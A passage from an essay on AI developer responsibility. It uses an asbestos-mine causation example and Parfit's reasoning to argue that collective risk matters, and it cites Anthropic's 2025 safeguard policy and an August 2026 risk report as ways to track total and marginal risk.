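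They also doubt that the reasoning would always protect a company in court. In their example, a worker develops a fatal cancer after working at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. No single mine could have prevented the cancer by taking precautions, so each could claim to have made no difference. Courts in some places would still hold all five liable. Like Parfit, these courts consider what the mines did together.

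This objection shows that other decisions matter besides the developer's, not that a developer should ignore its competitors when deciding what to release. A government can require every company to keep adequate safeguards, so that none has to choose between being careful and keeping its customers. Anthropic acknowledged this in its 2025 policy, promising that if it ever lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it would report the total risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the American government to reduce it. Its August 2026 risk report estimated both total and marginal risk, which makes it easier for outsiders to notice when small increases in risk have added up to a large one.
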